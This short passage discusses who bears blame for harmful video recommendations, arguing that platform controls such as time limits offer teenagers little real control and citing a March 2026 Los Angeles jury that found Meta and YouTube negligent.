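No employee is involved closely enough in a single video recommendation to be blamed for it, so blame tends to fall on the viewer or her parents. A platform can point out that she could have set a time limit or pressed "not interested". These controls do little, and hardly anyone uses some of them, so a teenager who kept watching had less control than the settings seem to offer. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 didn't accept that the choice was the viewer's alone.
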